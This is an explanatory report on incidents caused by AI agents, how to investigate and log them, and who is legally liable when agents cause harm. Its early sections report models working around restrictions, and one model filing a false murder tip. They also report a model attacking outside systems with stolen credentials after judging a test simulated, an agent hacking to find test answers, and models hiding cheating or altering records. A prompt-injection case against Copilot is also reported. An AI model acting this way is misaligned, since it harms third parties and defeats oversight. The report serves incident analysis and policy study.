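On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page belonged to a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields blank.

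The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They had no sign that software had written it. An agent identifier on the form would have told them in July whom to call. Anthropic had the transcript but took more than two months to find the case and report it. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reports that the police called the model's behaviour "unacceptable". *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials later met the company's representatives.

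#### Forms sent to a government website

Anthropic described the tip and other cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some of the other cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

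In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic did not name the agency, but Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies it as the State Department and reports 20 incomplete visa applications, sent in May and August after practice environments failed to load. Cross writes for a small outlet, so the count is less certain than the incident. If the dates are right, about five months passed between the first forms and the public report.

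Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A hospital could run into the same problem when it tests a renewal tool on a practice copy of the pharmacy queue. If the practice copy fails to load, the tool should have no way to reach the real queue.

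#### Security tests that reached real companies

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a security test had gained full access to the internet and spent five days breaking into outside computers. It targeted Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found three incidents (Fortune, 2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

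In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public library where programmers download software. The Decoder reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to enter more of its systems. The library's own security checks stopped the harm by removing the program within the hour, but Anthropic identified the incident only in its July review.

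Anthropic notified the affected parties. It also commissioned an investigation from METR, which received wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, according to SecurityWeek. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic check that runs while a model works. If the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This would be closer to human-on-the-loop oversight than searching old transcripts is.

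#### A computer that stopped working

The fifth incident happened in ordinary use. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent he had built to find his desktop computer on his home network and connect to it, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent connected, then went on to change the system until the computer was unusable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the case as an example of how much an agent's tools matter. Shlegeris noticed the problem himself and described it publicly. He was the agent's developer, its user and its only victim, so nobody had to work out who was responsible.

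### Few public cases from schools, clinics and banks

None of these incidents happened in a school, clinic or bank, and few incidents from those settings are public. The nearest case in education is a second-hand report that the Comet browser started grading in Canvas unprompted. In banking, unnamed people told a reporter that some outside agents seemed to be acting independently of their users. Utah's renewal pilot had no serious safety incidents in roughly its first three months, but physicians were checking every renewal before it took effect.

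The number is probably low partly because agents are not yet widely used, and clinics in particular have adopted them slowly. But institutions also have little reason to publish incidents. Banks' reports to their supervisors are generally confidential, patient privacy limits what a clinic can disclose, and a school that corrects a wrong grade may tell only the student.

Some incidents may also go unnoticed. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent can take an unexpected step while pursuing its assigned goal, and that a bank may struggle to spot the resulting weakness in real time. For example, a payment of the wrong amount to the right company looks like any other payment. Anthropic found its cases by searching for them, which a school with no transcripts cannot do. The lack of public cases is therefore not evidence that agents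 in these sectors are safe.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draw on news articles, while others accept voluntary submissions. Their entries typically record the sector, the type of harm and whether the system was already in use, which is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. For example, a college that reads about the Philadelphia tip can test whether its own agent stops before submitting a form.

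The databases cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody reports the total number of actions. Suppose a database lists ten wrong payments and two wrong prescription renewals. If agents made a million payments and 5,000 renewals, the error rates would be one in 100,000 and one in 2,500, so a renewal would be 40 times as likely to go wrong, even though the database lists fewer of those errors. These rates would be too low if people reported only some of the errors.

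An AI company that keeps all its transcripts can estimate how often incidents occur. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about two per 100,000, though the rate is rough because one incident can span several runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found a fourth. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, a pattern that someone comparing news articles would probably have missed. The rate applies only to Anthropic's tests, which ran without the cyber safeguards in its released products, and is of little use for estimating how often a bank's assistant would cause an incident.

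Databases are also weak on causes. The OECD's entry on Anthropic's security tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-written summary, with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The summary attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments, but in its September reassessment Anthropic also called the models' actions misaligned. Someone who relied on the OECD entry might fix the network connection without addressing the model's behaviour.

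Ezell and colleagues describe a similar problem with two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. In one, the vehicle handled unexpected braking poorly, and in the other, it misidentified a stop sign. Both could easily be filed in a database as collisions with similar injuries, although engineers would need to fix each problem differently.

### A framework for finding causes

Ezell and colleagues propose a method for investigating agent incidents, based on how investigators study accidents in fields such as aviation. It looks for a chain of causes of three kinds:

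- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the surrounding software that passes information between the model and its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task and setting. The user's request may be vague, a tool may be unavailable or too powerful, or a web page may contain hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in what the agent did. It may have overlooked information, misunderstood it, chosen a bad course of action or carried out a good one badly.

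The word "cognitive" only helps investigators describe which step went wrong, and does not imply a human-like mind. The categories can overlap, which is useful because different people can act on different causes. For example, if hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak a customer's data, the provider can improve its filters and the deployer can block the page.

The Philadelphia tip shows why one cause rarely explains an incident. The model didn't understand that it shouldn't practise on a form about a real murder. But Anthropic had also asked it to perform tasks on randomly selected pages, and had given it a tool that could submit forms on live websites. A more careful model might have stopped. A tool that could fill in forms but not submit them would also have prevented the tip, without relying on the model's judgement.

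To test such explanations, investigators need an activity log, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into an incident report from more sensitive material that companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Relevant extracts, with personal details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and identifiers |
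| System documentation | Exact model and system version, and links to public documents | Training methods, test results and a list of changes in each version |
| Tools | Which tools the agent had and what they could do | Each attempted action, how the agent gained access, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Public accounts often lack the material in the last column. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders still could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as suspicious and obeyed anyway. These faults might need different repairs, so without the logs nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the company made the right one.

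The framework doesn't cover causes specific to one field, such as a drug interaction, and it is limited by how little researchers still know about why models fail. It also depends on investigators with technical skill and on a secure way to share logs. Ezell and colleagues found that no dedicated system for sharing such data existed in 2025, and that regulators may lack the technical skill.

### One wrong payment, reconstructed

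A bank, clinic or school can start with a simpler log. For each action, it should record the instruction, the agent's permissions, the model version, each tool call, any approval, the result and any hand-off to another agent.

Suppose a bank's bill-paying assistant uses two agents. A bill reader from an outside supplier extracts the amount from each bill, and the bank's payment agent pays it. A water bill states that $43.20 is due now and that the company has charged $129.60 so far this year. The assistant pays $129.60. Three weeks later, the customer notices that she overpaid by $86.40.

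| Field | Entry in the log | What the bank cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1 June: pay each water bill when it arrives | Whether the customer asked for the larger amount |
| Permissions | Water company only; up to $150 without asking | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Model versions | Payment agent 4.2; bill reader 2.1, installed 8 June | Whether an update caused the error, and who else it affected |
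| Tool calls | 9 June, 07:14: open the bill; request a payment of $129.60 | Which document the assistant read and what it asked the payment system to do |
| Hand-off | Bill reader to payment agent: amount due, $129.60 | Which agent introduced the error |
| Approval | Not needed below $150 | Whether the customer saw the amount and confirmed it |
| Results | Copy of the bill; one payment of $129.60 accepted | What the bill stated, and whether money left the account once, twice or not at all |

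The bank's investigator can work backwards from the payment. The payment system sent exactly what the payment agent requested, and the agent requested the amount the bill reader had given it, so neither introduced the error. The copy of the bill gives $43.20 as the amount due, so the bill reader picked the wrong figure. Nobody caught the error because the $129.60 payment was below the customer's limit.

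The version number shows that the supplier had updated the bill reader the day before, so the bank can compare every bill since 8 June with the amount it paid. It might find 900 other customers who overpaid and refund them before they complain. Without the version number, the bank would probably refund one customer and close the case.

If the hand-off record were missing, the bank would know that its assistant had paid the wrong amount, but the supplier could claim that the bill reader had passed on $43.20 and the bank's agent had changed it. The dispute is even harder to settle when each company keeps only its own half of the record. A shared reference number for each task would at least let the two companies match their logs. The bank's access to the supplier's half depends largely on their contract.

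Even a complete log doesn't show why the bill reader used the wrong figure. To find out, the supplier could run the same version on the same bill a hundred times, then remove the yearly total and repeat the test. If the errors disappear, the layout of the bill probably caused them. This works only if the supplier still has the old version and its settings. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues want companies to give investigators secure access for this kind of test.

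The agent should not be able to change or delete entries in its own log. In simulated cases, Anthropic has seen agents alter records and mislabel a transcript. Claude did not try to hide evidence in the real incidents during security tests, but a bank shouldn't rely on that. Separate software should write each entry as the action happens.

### The agent's own explanation

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can learn a lot from it. In the security test that reached the public software library, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be on the real internet, and that publishing its program would then be a real attack. It went ahead after concluding that the environment was simulated, partly because the system date was 2026 (Virtualization Review, 2026). Without this text, an investigator might have assumed that the model never considered the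 danger.

The model's written reasons may still be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic tested them by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Its belief that nothing was real therefore cannot fully explain its actions, although its written reasoning suggested that it did.

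Training can make an agent's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about how to cheat, and the model learned to hide its cheating. A provider that trains its agent to write only acceptable reasons may get a log that looks cleaner but is less useful to an investigator.

An explanation requested after the event deserves even less weight. If the bank asks the bill reader to explain the $129.60 figure, the model will generate a plausible answer from the information it has at that point, and it may have been updated since it read the bill. The bank should treat the answer as a suggestion about where to look. The copy of the bill and the payment record are much better evidence because neither depends on the model's explanation.

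### How long to keep logs

An agent's log can contain a patient's full medical interview, a customer's emails or a student's essay. A clinic that keeps all of it forever creates a valuable target for thieves and gives its staff more to misuse. But if it deletes everything after a month, it can't investigate most complaints.

In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers an arrangement under which they stored nothing by default. If the false tip had come from a customer's agent under the 30-day policy, Anthropic would have deleted the transcript about seven weeks before 7 October.

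The EU AI Act sets a longer minimum, requiring providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, requires otherwise. Six months would have covered the false tip and, barely, the visa forms that Cross dates to May. It would also cover most disputed bills, because American customers generally have 60 days from receiving a statement to report an error. It is too short for a patient who stays on an outdated drug for two years, or a student who discovers a wrong grade when applying for a master's degree.

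Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that a company can extend when someone needs to investigate, with longer storage for uses where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as help with financial decisions. A deployer could also keep some parts of the log longer than others. The fields in the water bill example take up little space and reveal much less than the customer's whole inbox, so the bank could keep them for several years and delete the emails after six months. Once a customer complains, the bank should suspend deletion of everything connected with the payment.

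Storage is cheap if the log is mostly text. If the log for each payment takes 50 kilobytes, a million payments a month would produce 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If the agent works through a browser and the bank also saves 20 screenshots of half a megabyte for each payment, the total rises to about 10 terabytes a month. Staff to protect the logs, search them and remove personal details would probably cost more than the storage. A small school can't do much of this itself and will depend on its provider.

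### What the law already requires

#### Logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale and supervise its operation. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the fields to record. European standards bodies are supposed to supply that detail. Nannini and colleagues describe two relevant drafts, one covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other specifically about AI system logging. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. Until then, providers have to decide whether to record approvals and hand-offs.

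The Act's logging duties start at the same time as its other high-risk duties and, like them, will not cover the bank's assistant.

#### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
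- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must usually report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and also the authorities. The provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This matters for software because an engineer's first instinct is to install a fix, which can destroy the evidence.

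The Act separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that in a 2025 draft of its code of practice, the EU asked these companies for the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, but had not yet described how to do the analysis. The false tip would probably not qualify as serious, since it ended up in a spam folder. The attack that ran malicious code on 15 outside systems is much more likely to qualify, if the damage amounts to serious harm to property.

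The White House has responded more directly. Cross reports that in October its AI task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional". The demand does not cover the schools, clinics and banks that use the companies' products.

#### Medical devices

In the United States, a device manufacturer must generally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. If the renewal tool wrongly renews a blood thinner and the patient bleeds badly, the tool's provider would have to report it. If a pharmacist catches the error first, the provider may still have to report the malfunction, because this is one of the few reporting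 duties that cover near misses.

Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Physicians' offices have no such duty, so a small practice might never tell anyone. Reporting also depends on someone treating the tool as a device. A provider that considers its software exempt or administrative won't file a device report, and the clinic's patient would appear in the statistics, if at all, as an ordinary drug reaction.

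#### Banks

American banks must notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. The incident must have materially disrupted, or be reasonably likely to disrupt, the bank's services to a large share of its customers, a major line of business or the stability of the financial system. Incidents without an attacker, such as a failed software update, can count. EU banks must report major technology incidents within four hours of classifying them as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of them.

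One wrong water bill falls far below these thresholds. If someone deceived the assistant with a forged invoice, the bank might instead have to file a suspicious activity report, usually when at least $5,000 is involved. That report concerns the suspected crime and is confidential by law, so other banks would not learn from it how the assistant failed.

| Duty | Wrong bill payment | Wrong blood thinner renewal | Wrong final grade |
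|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act logs | No | Yes, if the tool is a device that needs outside assessment | Yes, if the agent evaluates the work |
| EU AI Act serious-incident report | No | Mostly left to medical-device rules | Only if it breaches fundamental rights, such as through discrimination |
| US device report | No | Yes, if the tool is a device and serious injury resulted or is likely if the error recurs | No |
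| US bank notice | Only if errors disrupt service on a large scale | No | No |

No general federal law requires American schools to report wrong grades to anyone outside the school, whether a teacher or an AI agent posted them. The right to seek a correction under FERPA helps only if the student or a parent notices the error.

Most of these duties depend on how serious a single event is, but an agent can make the same small mistake many times. If the faulty bill reader overcharged 900 customers by $86.40 each, they would lose $77,760 in total, and the bank would probably not have to send its regulator an incident notice. In its own procedures, a deployer can treat all errors with the same cause as one incident and investigate once the total passes a set amount. To do that, it has to know that the errors share a cause, and the easiest way to find out is to search the logs by model version.

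## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

A bank whose assistant overcharges 900 customers may be able to trace the error through its logs to a supplier's update, but that doesn't determine who should bear the $77,760 loss. The customers will ask the bank for their money back, and the bank will ask the supplier to cover the loss. The supplier may cite a clause in their contract. Courts have decided very few cases about agents, so liability depends mostly on rules that judges and legislators made for employees, products and simpler software.

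### From wrong answers to wrong actions

The best-known case about a chatbot's answers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. Its answer suggested that Moffatt could apply for the lower fare after booking, but the airline's staff later said this was not allowed. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

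Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on this information and lost money as a result. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but its reasoning is hard to fault.

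An agent can harm someone who never relied on anything it wrote, as when a bank's assistant sends a customer's payment to the wrong company. The customer doesn't have to prove that she believed a false statement, but without one she can't sue for misrepresentation. Courts in the United States and England generally restrict other negligence claims for purely financial loss, so negligence is a better route for a patient injured by a wrong prescription than for a customer with a wrong payment or a student with a wrong grade.

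### Negligence by the deployer

A patient who sues a clinic for negligence has to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonable clinic would, and that this failure caused an injury the law compensates. A clinic clearly owes its patients this duty. Carelessness is harder to prove, because a careful clinic might still have an agent that gets one renewal in a thousand wrong.

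The patient therefore has to find fault with something people did. For example, the clinic may never have tested the tool on patients with kidney disease, or may have let it renew blood thinners when it could not see blood test results. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a wrong renewal obviously is. This weakens any argument by the clinic that nobody could have predicted the agent's particular mistake.

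Causation can be a bigger obstacle. Suppose the clinic carelessly switched off physician approval, and the agent then renewed a drug that injured a patient. If the physicians had been approving forty renewals at a time without reading them, the clinic could argue that their approval would have changed nothing. This defence would be awkward, since the clinic would be admitting to a different failure. But the patient would have to prove that failure too, and show that a physician who read the file would have refused the renewal.

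### Professional malpractice

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and courts judge it by what a competent member of the same profession would have done. In the United States, the patient usually needs an expert witness to explain that standard. When the renewal tool only made suggestions, the physician who signed the prescription was the obvious person to sue. Once the tool issues renewals itself, there may be no professional who looked at the case.

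The patient could still sue the physician whose name is on the prescription for failing to supervise the tool, or the clinic for adopting it. Utah's pilot left this right in place. The standard of care is also likely to change. Few experts would now defend a physician who let software renew blood thinners without review, but if agents turn out to be safer than busy physicians, experts may come to criticise a physician who refused to use one.

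Teachers face much less risk of this kind. Since the 1970s, American courts have mostly refused to hear claims for "educational malpractice", partly because judges don't want to decide how schools should teach. If an agent posts the wrong grade and a student loses a scholarship, she will usually have to appeal within the school or argue that it broke its own rules. Even if an appeal corrects the grade, it seldom compensates her for the lost scholarship.

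### Contracts made by software

To claim for breach of contract, the customer has to show that the bank made a promise, such as to pay only the amount due on each bill, that it broke the promise, and that she lost money. She does not usually have to prove that the bank was careless. But the contract may limit what she can recover, and the payee or a classmate may have no contract to rely on.

American law has long accepted that software can make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person's review. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knows about it. A customer whose personal agent buys a non-refundable ticket therefore can't escape the contract just because she never saw the terms.

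The Act protects people from some of their own mistakes. If a customer types 100 when she means 10, and the shop's software gives her no chance to correct it, she may be able to cancel. She has no such right if her own agent orders 100 instead of 10. A separate federal law requires the software's action to be "legally attributable" to the person it binds, and a court might decide that a hijacked agent's action does not meet this condition.

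In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The exchange argued that the contracts rested on a mistake the seller must have known about. Because the program only followed its programmer's instructions, the Court of Appeal considered what he knew when he wrote it, and found that the exchange had to honour the trades. This approach is difficult to apply to an agent based on a language model, because no programmer chose the price in advance.

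### The law of agency

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses it to describe the problems that AI agents create. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It is unclear whether the agent may use any website, how often it must report back and whether it can pass some of the work to another agent. With a human broker, agency law fills these gaps based on what the broker could reasonably believe the client wanted. It also requires the broker to be loyal to the client.

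This is a sensible way to interpret an instruction to an AI agent, but the doctrine doesn't fully apply. Kolt notes that a legal agency relationship requires both the agent and the principal to consent. Software cannot give legal consent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, therefore treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

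Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI agents. A bank can pay a broker a commission, check her work and take her to court. None of these methods suits software that makes decisions nobody can fully explain and acts far too fast for a person to monitor. He argues that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure.

The difference also affects who can be sued. If a broker steals from a client, the client can sue both the broker and her firm. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the client needs to find a person or company behind it. On the other hand, an employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was pursuing her own business, and a deployer would struggle to argue that about a tool, even one that had worked around its restrictions.

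### Product liability

Negligence and malpractice claims focus on the people who used the tool. A product liability claim is usually against the tool's provider. The claimant may not need to prove carelessness, but she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this route much more useful for software. Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 directive it replaces covered software. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems, whether they run on a device or over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. EU countries have to apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so older versions will remain under the previous rules.

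A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product can reasonably be expected to be used and whether it can learn or gain new features after its sale. Three of the directive's rules matter especially for agents:

- **Updates.** A provider normally has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control.
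- **Evidence.** If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the provider can try to rebut this.
- **Complexity.** A court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes the point excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

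These rules would help a patient injured by a faulty renewal tool. She could ask for the log and the test results. The provider could not exclude its liability to her by contract, or avoid it by showing that the tool was safe before last month's update. A clinic might also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the tool outside the provider's control.

The directive would give the bank customer and the student little help. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial loss such as an overpaid water bill or a lost scholarship. In 2022 the European Commission proposed another directive that would have made negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. People with financial losses therefore still depend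 mainly on contract, payment law and each country's own negligence rules.

American product liability law varies by state, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. If the FDA cleared the renewal tool through its 510(k) process, that clearance would not normally prevent an injured patient from suing under state law.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Companies sometimes try a newer version of Air Canada's argument, claiming that an autonomous system caused the harm and that nobody is to blame. California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars this defence. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule therefore covers providers, deployers and anyone who modifies a system in between.

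The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The clinic can't claim that its agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the patient's illness caused the injury, or that the provider was mostly at fault.

The law also creates no new right to compensation. *AB 316 (Krell)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, sets out the existing rule that people are liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Claimants in negligence cases still have to prove that lack of care. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology lobby TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

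Defendants can no longer avoid liability by arguing that an agent acted by itself, but they can still argue that they could not have foreseen what it would do. They will probably test the boundary between these two arguments. A court that accepted the second too readily would restore most of the protection the first used to give. It can avoid this by asking whether the company should have foreseen that kind of harm when it gave the agent its permissions.

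### Who bears the loss from a payment

Payment law has more precise rules than negligence or contract law, because legislators wanted customers to get their money back without a lawsuit. Most of these rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. This is harder to determine when an agent makes the payment, because the customer may have authorised it to pay bills in general without knowing about that particular payment.

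#### Authorisation in the United States

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects American consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft usually loses no more than $50. If she takes longer, she may lose up to $500, or more if she fails to report transfers within 60 days of the statement that shows them. Business accounts have different rules.

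A transfer is unauthorised if another person initiates it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit. But if the customer gave that person the means of access, such as her password, she is generally responsible for that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. According to the official commentary, this applies even if a relative or colleague exceeds the authority she gave.

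Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* points out that it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under this exception. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the agent's provider qualifies, but the software itself does not seem to. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the bank can argue that the customer gave the provider her password. If it runs on her own laptop, the bank can argue that she made the payment herself with a tool. Either way, she would probably bear the cost of the agent's mistake. Arguing that software isn't a person would not help her much, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it.

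She has a much stronger case if a criminal steals her password from the provider, because she never gave the criminal access. Prompt injection is a harder case. If hidden text in an invoice makes her agent pay a criminal, she can argue that the criminal initiated the payment through her agent. The bank can reply that the payment came from an agent she had chosen to give access to her account. Both arguments are plausible, and the regulation was not written with this situation in mind.

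If the case reaches court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised. It may lack the evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from an industry conference that a bank can see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. Even the full instruction may not show whether the user authorised the purchase. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes an agent that books a connecting flight within the user's limits but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that she only authorised a ticket she could actually use. Under the commentary on exceeding authority, this argument may well fail against her bank, though she might have a claim against the agent's provider.

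A credential with limits recorded at the bank would prevent some of these disputes, because the bank could not easily claim that a customer authorised a payment above her limit. It would not help with a useless ticket that cost less than the limit.

The customer is in a better position when the bank's own assistant makes the mistake. Regulation E treats an incorrect transfer as an error, which the bank must investigate and correct. The bank generally has 10 business days, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. The customer who overpaid her water bill should therefore get her money back, even if the bank can't recover it from its supplier.

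#### Banks' terms for outside agents

In November 2026, several large American banks changed their terms to put more of the risk on customers. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that Citi updated its online user agreement. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, says the new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if the agent has been hacked. It also reports similar changes at JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens. According to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026), the banks are in effect telling customers that they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked.

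These terms may be partly unenforceable. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let customers sign away the rights it gives them, so a bank can't use its terms to make a thief's transfer an authorised one. Under the official commentary, carelessness such as writing a PIN on a bank card doesn't increase a customer's liability either. The terms are more likely to hold for an agent's ordinary mistakes, because Regulation E already seems to leave those losses with the customer. But even an unenforceable clause can save a bank money if it discourages customers from asking for refunds.

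On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether lenders were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for losses from AI agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was among those examining the issue. These examinations do not establish that any bank broke the law.

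The banks have a reasonable case too. They did not choose the agents and can't inspect them. If they had to refund every payment that a customer blamed on her agent, some customers would blame it for purchases they regretted. But the terms, as reported, don't distinguish these customers from the victims of a hack.

According to Albu, American officials see a possible need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster asked in June whether the country was legally ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent. If Congress doesn't act, the courts will probably have to decide. Financial services lawyers told Law360 that the use of agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and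 lead to litigation (*AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

#### Consent and authentication in Britain and the EU

In Britain and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. She can consent to a single payment or a series, which suits an agent that pays bills within fixed limits. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to cover the first £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU, and she can lose the whole sum if she was grossly negligent with her security details.

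Banks must also apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) explains that this requires at least two independent elements from three categories: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). An agent can't provide a fingerprint, and giving it the PIN would defeat the purpose. For online payments, the authentication generally also has to be linked to a particular amount and payee, and an agent may not know either when the customer sets it up.

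Freshfields suggests that the customer could authenticate herself once and give the agent a limited token. Under an existing exception, a bank can skip authentication for a payee on the customer's trusted list, which could include her electricity company. The exception for recurring payments is less useful because it requires the same amount every time, and bills vary. None of the rules explicitly cover authentication by anything other than a human, so Freshfields says firms may need guidance from regulators.

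If a bank lets a payment through without the required authentication and the customer did not consent, the customer generally owes nothing unless she acted fraudulently. The bank therefore has a financial reason to require a proper credential from an agent and refuse a borrowed password.

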